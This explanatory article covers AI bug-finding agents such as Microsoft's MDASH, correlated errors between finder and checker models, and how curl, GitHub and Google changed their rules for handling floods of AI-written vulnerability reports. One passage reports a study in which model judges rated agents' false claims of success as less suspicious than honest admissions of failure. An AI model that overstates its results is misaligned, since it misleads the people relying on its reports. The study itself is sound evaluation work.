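MDASH is a vulnerability scanner that combines debate with running code. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes a harness with more than 100 specialised agents, which use several different models and pass findings through these stages:

1. **Prepare.** The system indexes the source code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker could get in.
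2. **Scan.** Agents called auditors examine parts of the code and report candidates, each with a hypothesis and evidence.
3. **Validate.** Agents called debaters argue for and against each candidate, mainly about whether an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw.
4. **Deduplicate.** The system merges candidates that describe the same flaw, for example because one patch would fix both.
5. **Prove.** Agents build an input that should trigger the flaw and run it, with a crash detector where that is suitable.

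One flaw it found was in the Windows service that sets up encrypted network connections. The service copied a record that contained a memory address, so both records pointed to the same memory, and the service later released that memory twice. An attacker could trigger this with two network packets and potentially take over the machine. The relevant code was spread over six files. The best evidence was another place in the code where the programmers had handled the same kind of copy correctly, and an auditor had to notice the difference. The debaters then had to consider whether the two records shared the memory and whether a stranger's packets could reach that code.

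The proving stage is the strongest part of this design, but Microsoft says it applies only "where the bug class admits it". Some findings can therefore finish the process supported only by the debate. Proving a bug can also require expert help. For a Windows component that manages log files, Microsoft wrote an extension that encodes the file format in enough detail to build a log file that triggers the suspected flaw.

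### The test on 21 planted bugs

Microsoft ran MDASH on StorageDrive, a sample device driver it uses to interview security researchers. The driver contains 21 deliberate vulnerabilities, and Microsoft has never published it, so the models are very unlikely to have seen it in training. MDASH found all 21 and reported no false positives.

This is a good result, but it comes from one run on one program. Someone chose the 21 bugs to be suitable for an interview, so they are not a random sample of the bugs MDASH will encounter. Even if they were, the Wilson interval for its recall would run from 85 to 100 per cent. A driver with 21 planted bugs also has unusually many bugs to find. In code that experts have cleaned up for years, an agent has far more opportunities to suspect a bug that isn't there.

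Microsoft also tested recall on old versions of two Windows components. MDASH found 27 of 28 past vulnerabilities in one and all 7 in the other. Its agents draw on research into past vulnerabilities and their patches, so the test would be too easy if that research included these cases.

CyberGym, a public benchmark, tests the proving stage more directly. The system receives source code and a short description of a known vulnerability, and must produce an input that triggers it. MDASH succeeded in 88.45 per cent of 1,507 tasks. All of the vulnerabilities are real, so discarding those MDASH could not reproduce would have meant losing about 174 real bugs. Some failures had mundane causes, such as an input formatted for the wrong fuzzer.

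Microsoft announced these results together with 16 Windows vulnerabilities, four of them critical, that its engineers had found using MDASH. It did not publish a general false positive rate or the number of candidates from which the 16 remained, as iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* points out. If there were 20 candidates, that would suggest the auditors were accurate, but if there were 2,000, it would mean that the later stages, or Microsoft's engineers, had filtered out nearly all of them.

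### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

Results on other people's software are more informative, because the maintainers have to accept them. Microsoft researchers used MDASH on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and sent 59 bug reports to its developers. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) reports 38 merged fixes and 33 CVE records. The researchers also demonstrated eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. If each fix corresponds to one report, developers had fixed 64 per cent of the reported bugs by 11 November, so at least that share were real. Fixes for others may still have been on their way.

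A pilot with GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, shows how much filtering can come before a report. The two companies turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, at most one finding in twenty became a report, and the projects received an average of 16 or 17 reports each instead of more than 300 raw findings.

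This saves the maintainers a lot of work, but the size of the reduction doesn't measure the checker's accuracy. A filter can shrink a list by removing duplicates and false reports, or by discarding real bugs that are hard to prove. Telling these apart requires the number of findings dropped at each stage, the maintainers' verdicts on the 99, and a human check of some of the discarded findings.

The people who use MDASH do not treat it as the last check. The Windows security team, quoted in Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark advancing security at AI speed* (2026), says that MDASH extends the reach of security teams and does not replace them. Tanium, a software company that tested MDASH on its own product, put the findings through further automated checks and expert review before sending them to its developers.

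### What a checker's mistakes do to the total

A checker can pass a false report or reject a real bug. In an invented example, an agent reports 1,000 candidates, of which 200 are real, so precision is 20 per cent before any checking. Three checkers might change the list as follows:

| Checker | Real bugs passed | False reports passed | Precision afterwards | Real bugs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
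| Lenient: passes 95% of real bugs and 40% of false reports | 190 | 320 | 37% | 10 |
| Moderate: passes 90% and 10% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 20 |
| Strict: passes 60% and 1% | 120 | 8 | 94% | 80 |

The strict checker has the highest precision, but it discards 40 per cent of the real bugs. This may suit a maintainer who has time for only 130 reports, but it would be a bad choice for a company that wants to find every flaw in its own product before an attacker does. A publisher who reports only precision has an incentive to prefer the strict checker.

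Precision also depends on how many of the candidates are real. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 are. The moderate checker now passes 18 real bugs and 98 false reports, so its precision falls from 69 per cent to 16. Its error rates are the same as before, but it has more false reports to misjudge. A checker that had high precision on a program full of planted bugs can therefore have much lower precision on mature software.

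### When the finder and the checker share a blind spot

Microsoft argues that a finding becomes more credible when a debater tries to refute it and fails, and it describes one of its models as an "independent counterpoint". The first point is right, but how much more credible the finding becomes depends on whether the debater would have caught the mistake. In terms of odds,

odds after checking = odds before × P(passes | real) / P(passes | false)

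where the two probabilities are the chances that the checker passes a real bug and a false report. In the example with 200 real bugs, the odds that a candidate is real are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. The moderate checker passes 90 per cent of real bugs and 10 per cent of false reports, which multiplies the odds by 9. They become 9 to 4, or 69 per cent.

Now suppose that most of the false reports come from one mistake: treating the program's settings file as something strangers can supply, when only its administrator can. A checker that makes the same mistake might pass 80 per cent of the false reports, along with 90 per cent of the real bugs. A pass then multiplies the odds that a report is real by only 1.125. This raises the chance that it is real from 20 to 22 per cent, even though the checker passes 82 per cent of all the agent's reports.

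This is correlated error, which means the finder and the checker tend to be wrong about the same reports. It also limits how much additional checkers help. If a second moderate checker makes mistakes independently of the first, it passes 8 of the 80 false reports that got through, and precision rises from 69 to 95 per cent. If it instead passes half of the 80, precision reaches only 80 per cent. Either way, it also discards another 18 real bugs.

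Using models from different companies does not guarantee independence. Advani compared how five judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, scored false successes and admitted failures in the customer service runs. Every judge, with every prompt, rated the admitted failure as more suspicious than the false success in at least 70 per cent of pairs. A majority vote among the five would have kept this bias. The overlap between a bug-finding agent and its checker could be larger or smaller than the overlap among these customer service judges. But the duplicate reports that Torvalds complained about show that people with the same tools find the same bugs, so they probably miss some of the same ones.

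An operator can reduce the overlap by giving the checker different information. In Zhao and colleagues' system, the checking agent cannot see the first agent's reasoning, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can't influence it. A checker could also receive the project's documentation and threat model, which might correct the belief about the settings file.

A crash detector helps more, because it doesn't depend on how a model understood the code. But a shared mistake can also get into the test. If both models wrongly believe that an attacker can control the settings file, they can write a malicious one, get a real crash and agree that they have proved a vulnerability.

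To measure correlated error, people have to label some of the finder's reports as true or false without seeing the checker's verdicts, then calculate how often the checker passes the false ones. How often it passes another model's false reports may be a poor guide to this rate.

### Which bugs still need a person

Automated checking works best for faults with a clear outcome that a machine can observe, such as memory errors, crashes on valid input and failures of the maintainers' tests. For these, a model can build the program and prepare the input, and other software can record what happens. A person may only need to confirm that the set-up matches real use.

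Another model can also check claims of ordinary logic errors if it has to demonstrate the fault and the expected result is plain from the code or its documentation. The panel of model judges in the study by Paina and colleagues had to demonstrate each bug, and it usually agreed with a person when both reached a verdict. It did far better than Advani's judges, but the tasks and models differed too much to attribute the gap to running code.

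When nobody has written down the expected behaviour, a person still has to decide whether something is a bug. A second model can repeat the demonstration that the office program lets managers read unfinished drafts, but it can't settle whether the company wants them to have that access. A person also has to judge reports of bugs that no one has managed to reproduce because they depend on special hardware or rare timing.

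Judging whether a bug is a vulnerability is harder to automate than checking that it exists. A checker that ran every reproducer correctly could have passed nearly all of the 45 reports that curl received in November. Maintainers had to draw on their knowledge of how people use curl to decide that only five were vulnerabilities.

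## What to require before accepting or publishing a count

An agent can write a bug report in minutes, but the people who receive it may need hours or days to check it. That checking rarely takes any of the sender's time, so they lose almost nothing by sending a doubtful report. In 2026, many projects and companies changed their rules to shift some of the work back to the sender.

### What a report costs the recipient

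Curl's security team had seven members in 2025, and several of them usually worked on each report (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that each report takes a maintainer two to eight hours.

If a report takes t hours to check on average, and a share p of the reports are real, then

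hours of checking per real bug = t / p

At four hours per report, a recipient spends 8 hours for each real bug if half the reports are real, and 80 hours if only 5 per cent are. The second case is realistic, since Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the reports curl received in 2025 were legitimate. In one week of April 2026, curl received seven reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's weekly email, *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. At two to eight hours per report, checking all seven to find that one vulnerability took between 14 and 56 hours.

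The formula leaves out repairs. If n reports arrive each week and a real bug takes f hours to fix, the weekly work is

n × (t + p × f)

Suppose 20 reports arrive, each takes four hours to check, and each real bug takes ten hours to fix. The total is 90 hours if 5 per cent of the reports are real, and 180 hours if 50 per cent are. The higher precision reduces the time spent per real bug from 90 hours to 18, but increases the total because there are more bugs to fix.

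The reports curl receives became much more accurate in 2026, but their number kept growing. It received 18 on one day in May, which Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, compares with two months' worth two years earlier. By late October, about ten were arriving each day (Stenberg 2026, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). Even at two hours each, checking ten reports takes 20 hours, not including the time to fix any bugs.

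A rejected report can also keep taking up time. In December 2025, someone reported that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The project fixed the bug but decided it wasn't a vulnerability because it was so unlikely to matter. The reporter appealed to MITRE in February. MITRE asked the project to explain its decision, asked again in May and June, and agreed with the project on 24 June.

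### How recipients changed their rules

Curl had paid people for reporting vulnerabilities through a bug bounty since 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), on his blog daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg announced that the bounty would end on 31 January 2026. He hoped that removing the money would stop people from sending reports they had not checked.

At the same time, curl left HackerOne, a platform for managing vulnerability reports, and began taking them through GitHub. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg calls the move to GitHub a mistake. GitHub sent the full text of confidential reports by email, and the team couldn't publish rejected reports, label them or discuss them without the reporter seeing.

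The bounty did not return, and the invented reports mostly disappeared. By April, the share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had risen to about 15 or 16 per cent, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts. At four hours per report, that is about 26 hours of checking per confirmed vulnerability, down from at least 80 in 2025.

Ending the bounty probably helped, but it can't explain a change that reached many other projects. The models were also improving over the same months. In a poll mentioned in the summary, dozens of other projects, including Linux and Firefox, saw the same trend. *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (Catanzaro, 2026) also describes a drastic improvement at GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux.

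In July, curl accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts, to give its maintainers a rest. Then, on 26 October, it began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on its public issue tracker and to send only high and critical ones privately. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that over 90 per cent of submissions in recent years could quickly be judged less than high severity. He wants outsiders to help assess reports, write advisories and look for gaps in the fixes. He considered ignoring low-severity flaws, but concluded that if curl refused to issue a CVE record for a real vulnerability, someone else would.

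Anyone can now comment on a report while curl is assessing it, and can dispute the verdict afterwards (Stenberg 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). This lets attackers read about a flaw before users have the fix. Stenberg also concedes that handling a report takes as much work in public as in private, so the policy helps only if other people do some of that work. Within days, curl's maintainers reached initial verdicts on the first large batch, the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner, but one batch is too little evidence to judge the policy.

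GitHub kept its bug bounty and raised the standard of proof. *Raising the bar*, its May 2026 post, requires a working demonstration that an attacker can cross a security boundary. A report that describes only what "could" happen counts as incomplete. Researchers must also check their tools' output and read GitHub's list of findings it doesn't accept. Reporting something on that list may lower their HackerOne reputation score. For minor findings that lead to a fix, GitHub now gives branded merchandise instead of money. The post announces these rules but offers no evidence of their effect.

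In March, Google also began requiring better proof from people who reported bugs in its open-source software, because many AI-written reports made up the way to trigger a bug or described one with little effect on security (CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026)). On 1 October, it suspended most of the programme by no longer accepting reports of vulnerabilities in that software. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026)). Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, but has not promised to reopen the rest of the programme.

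The March rule evidently didn't solve Google's problem. One reason may be that a convincing reproducer now takes little effort to produce, so asking for one no longer discourages careless senders. Another may be Google's rewards, which ranged from $100 to $31,337, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Curl pays nothing and gets mostly accurate reports. This comparison only weakly supports Stenberg's view of incentives, because Google's programme covers many products and may use a stricter definition of "valid".

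### What the rules cost honest reporters

People who find real vulnerabilities lose income when a bounty closes. InfoWorld reports that Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, stopped paying rewards after losing its funding from the Internet Bug Bounty. The large number of reports also delays answers to good ones. Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher, told Help Net Security that he can't see himself continuing to send original work to programmes that treat him like an unknown sender, even those he has contributed to for a decade.

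Requiring proof can also exclude real flaws, because someone may understand a bug but be unable to demonstrate it if it depends on rare hardware or timing. Patchstack, which collects security reports about website plugins, now accepts only certain types of vulnerability and zero-days with a working exploit that takes over the whole site under default settings (*Report new vulnerability*). That saves a lot of checking, but anyone who finds a lesser flaw has to report it elsewhere.

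Catanzaro argues against asking reporters for much extra work. He says that reporting is a voluntary service and that people who face too many demands will move on to another project or publish the flaw elsewhere. He also opposes the bans on AI-written reports that some GNOME maintainers have adopted, because nearly all vulnerability reports now involve AI. Stenberg agrees that such reports can't be ignored, since many describe real flaws. Sensible rules should therefore require a report to be correct and usable, whatever tool produced it.

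### Rules for accepting reports

A project could ask each sender to do the following:

1. **State the exact version tested, and try the latest one.** Maintainers can then run the same code and avoid bugs they have already fixed. Curl also wants to know the earliest affected version, because the advisory must list it.
2. **Include a reproducer.** It shows that something goes wrong, and developers can turn it into a permanent test. If the sender leaves it out, a maintainer has to write one.
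3. **Search for earlier reports and list the searches.** People with the same tools find the same bugs, as the Linux security list discovered. Senders with several findings should also check them against one another.
4. **Describe the attacker.** The report should say what access the attacker needs, what they gain and which security promise the bug breaks. This catches ordinary bugs before anyone treats them as vulnerabilities.
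5. **Propose a fix where possible.** A fix shows what the sender believes the cause to be, and even an imperfect one gives developers a start.
6. **Begin with a few sentences in the sender's own words.** Someone who can't explain the bug briefly probably doesn't understand it well enough to answer questions.
7. **Keep to a limit on open reports.** The total work depends on how many reports arrive as well as on how good they are.

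A September case shows how much a good reproducer can help. Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's scanner to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file with curl. The report, which a ban on AI-assisted submissions would have excluded, came with a container image that reproduced the problem. In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg calls both the report and the reproducer "awesome". Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated its severity high and released the next version two weeks early.

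Describing the attacker is easier if the project publishes what it doesn't consider a vulnerability. Curl's vulnerability disclosure policy excludes, for example, small memory leaks, most simple crashes caused by a malicious server, and faults that occur only when a program uses curl in an undocumented way. GitHub's examples include harmful code in a project that the user chose to download.

A bug report should not have to include a fix. Researchers at the password manager company 1Password found that 49.3 per cent of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). A maintainer who trusts such a patch may close the report while users remain exposed. Reviewing patches also takes time, and some people who are good at finding bugs don't know the program well enough to fix them.

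Stenberg and Catanzaro disagree about how long reports should be. Stenberg, who once received a 736-line report (*[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*), complains that AI-written reports explain everything several times. Catanzaro replies that nobody with 100 bugs to report will spend months rewriting the text. But in his guide to excellent vulnerability reports, Stenberg requests a short human introduction followed by the full report, and Catanzaro says he might write a quick summary. Both should be able to accept a rule that requires the introduction but not a rewrite of the full report.

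A limit on the number of reports should exempt severe flaws, so that no one has to hold back a critical report while waiting for answers about minor ones. Curl allows each contributor two open pull requests (proposed code changes) at a time. It sets no such limit on vulnerability reports, but Stenberg asks people with several findings to check first how the project wants to receive them. Any limit leaves real bugs unreported for longer, and an attacker with the same tools may find them in the meantime.

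### What a publisher should disclose

Someone who publishes a total should give readers enough information to work out what it means:

| Item | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Whether the number counts candidates, confirmed findings or fixes | Readers take unchecked reports for real bugs |
| Unit | Reports, root causes or CVE records | One mistake counts many times, or many count once |
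| Checker | Who judged the findings, and whether they ran the reproducers | "Verified" may mean that a model agreed with itself |
| Sample | How many findings the checkers examined and how they chose them | Precision among the best findings passes for precision among all |
| Losses | False, unreproduced, duplicate, already known and withdrawn findings, including those a filter removed | The total shows only the successes |
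| Severity | Separate ratings from the agent, the checker and the maintainer | Readers take the agent's rating for an expert's |
| Search | Projects, versions and the share of files the agent opened | Readers assume that unsearched code is clean |
| Cost | Model fees and hours of checking | A larger budget looks like a better agent |

Anthropic's dashboard is a useful model for the first few items, although it doesn't include costs or the amount of code searched. Readers can filter its counts by the source of the severity rating and then see how many findings that source hasn't rated.

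A publisher has good reason to withhold the location of an unfixed bug, because it could help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to a count of duplicates or an hourly total. If cost figures might reveal something to competitors, a rough range would still help readers.

### What a hash commitment can prove

Outsiders can't check a bug that is still secret. A publisher can partly solve this problem with a hash commitment, which means publishing a hash of the finding's text before releasing the text itself. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, which turns a text of any length into 512 bits, usually written as 128 letters and digits. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

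It works as follows:

1. The publisher writes down the details of a finding and computes the hash of that text.
2. It publishes the hash and keeps the text secret.
3. After the maintainer has had time to fix the bug, it publishes the text.
4. Anyone can compute the hash of the text and compare it with the one published earlier.

If the hash of the revealed text matches the hash published earlier, the publisher had exactly that text at the time and can't have invented or rewritten the finding afterwards. The publisher has to keep the text unchanged, because even an extra space would change the hash. A short text also needs random characters added before hashing. Otherwise an attacker could guess likely descriptions, compute their hashes and learn about the bug early.

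An entry in Anthropic's ledger shows only a hash and a date until Anthropic reports the bug to the maintainer. The entry then shows the status and severity ratings, and the project's name and the type of bug appear when the disclosure window closes.

Anthropic says the dates in its ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. To prove that a finding existed by 1 June, an outsider therefore needs a copy of the ledger that someone else saved by then, for example in a web archive.

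A matching hash also doesn't show that the bug is real, because a publisher can commit to a false report as easily as to a true one. Two descriptions of the same bug have different hashes, so the number of entries can exceed the number of distinct bugs. A hash can't show that the bug was unknown, that its severity rating is right or that an agent found it without help.

Selective disclosure is harder to detect. A publisher could commit to 1,000 guesses, reveal the 50 that proved correct and leave the rest sealed. Readers should compare the revealed entries with the whole list, including withdrawals. This comparison still misses findings that were never listed. Anthropic commits only to findings it has reported or plans to report, so candidates that its reviewers rejected earlier may never appear.

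A publisher could strengthen the method by releasing a hash of every candidate bug report before review and letting an outside auditor choose some of the reports at random. The auditor would read those reports in confidence, check them against the hashes and test the bugs. Outsiders would then have an estimate of the share of all candidates that are real bugs, while the details stayed secret.

### A complete invented example

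In this invented example, a company announces that its agent reviewed all 600 source files in version 4.2 of an email program and found 120 security bugs, 30 of them of high or critical severity. The company gives the reports, their reproducers and the transcript to two engineers who had no part in the search.

The engineers have time to check 75 reports. They decide to check all 30 that the agent rated high or critical, and let a computer pick 45 of the other 90 at random. Each of those 45 then represents two of the 90.

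They first check validity by running each reproducer on a clean copy of version 4.2. In the severe group, 27 reports are real, two are false and one doesn't reproduce. In the random half of the other group, 36 are real, six are false and three don't reproduce. They estimate that the whole list contains 27 + 2 × 36 = 99 real reports, so precision is about 83 per cent, which would be a flattering figure if the company published it alone.

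To find duplicates, the engineers repair each real bug and rerun the reproducers for all 120 reports, including the 45 they didn't pick. They sort the list by the agent's severity rating and count only the first real report of each bug. They then search the project's public records and ask the maintainers to search the private ones. Finally, the maintainers decide which of the remaining bugs are vulnerabilities and rate their severity.

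| Reports still counted | Severe group, all 30 checked | Other group, 45 of 90 checked | Estimate for all 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 27 | 36 | 99 |
| First report of the bug | 20 | 26 | 72 |
| Not already known | 17 | 23 | 63 |
| Vulnerability | 12 | 7 | 26 |
| High or critical | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The engineers checked the whole severe group, so only the other group adds sampling error. The share of its reports that describe new, distinct bugs is 23 / 45, or 0.511. The margin for the group is

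90 × 1.96 × √(0.511 × 0.489 / 45) × √((90 − 45) / (90 − 1)) ≈ 9

This is the usual formula multiplied by the size of the group and by a final factor. That factor reduces the margin because the engineers checked half of the group, so only the other half has to be estimated. The estimate for the full list is therefore 63 new bugs, with an interval from 54 to 72, and 26 vulnerabilities, with an interval from 19 to 33.

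The randomly chosen half that was checked contained no severe bugs, but there might be some in the other half. If the full group of 90 had five severe bugs, checking a random half would miss all of them only about 3 per cent of the time, so there are probably no more than four.

The reports that didn't reproduce add another uncertainty. The full list has about seven of them, and if all were real, new and distinct bugs, the estimate would rise from 63 to about 70.

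The transcript shows that the agent opened 410 of the 600 files, so the claim about a complete review is false. Checking took 300 hours, or four per report, and confirmed 40 new bugs directly, at 7.5 hours each. The agent's model fees were $3,000. The company can now replace its announcement with this:

> Our agent filed 120 reports on version 4.2 after opening 410 of its 600 source files. Two engineers from outside the project checked all 30 reports that the agent had rated high or critical, and a random 45 of the other 90. We estimate that the 120 reports describe 63 distinct bugs that the maintainers didn't know about (95% interval 54 to 72). About 26 of these are vulnerabilities (19 to 33). The maintainers rated six of them high or critical, and there may be a few more among the reports we haven't checked. Of the other 57 reports, we estimate that 27 are duplicates, 9 describe known bugs,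 14 are false and 7 did not reproduce. The search cost $3,000 in model fees, and the checking took 300 hours.
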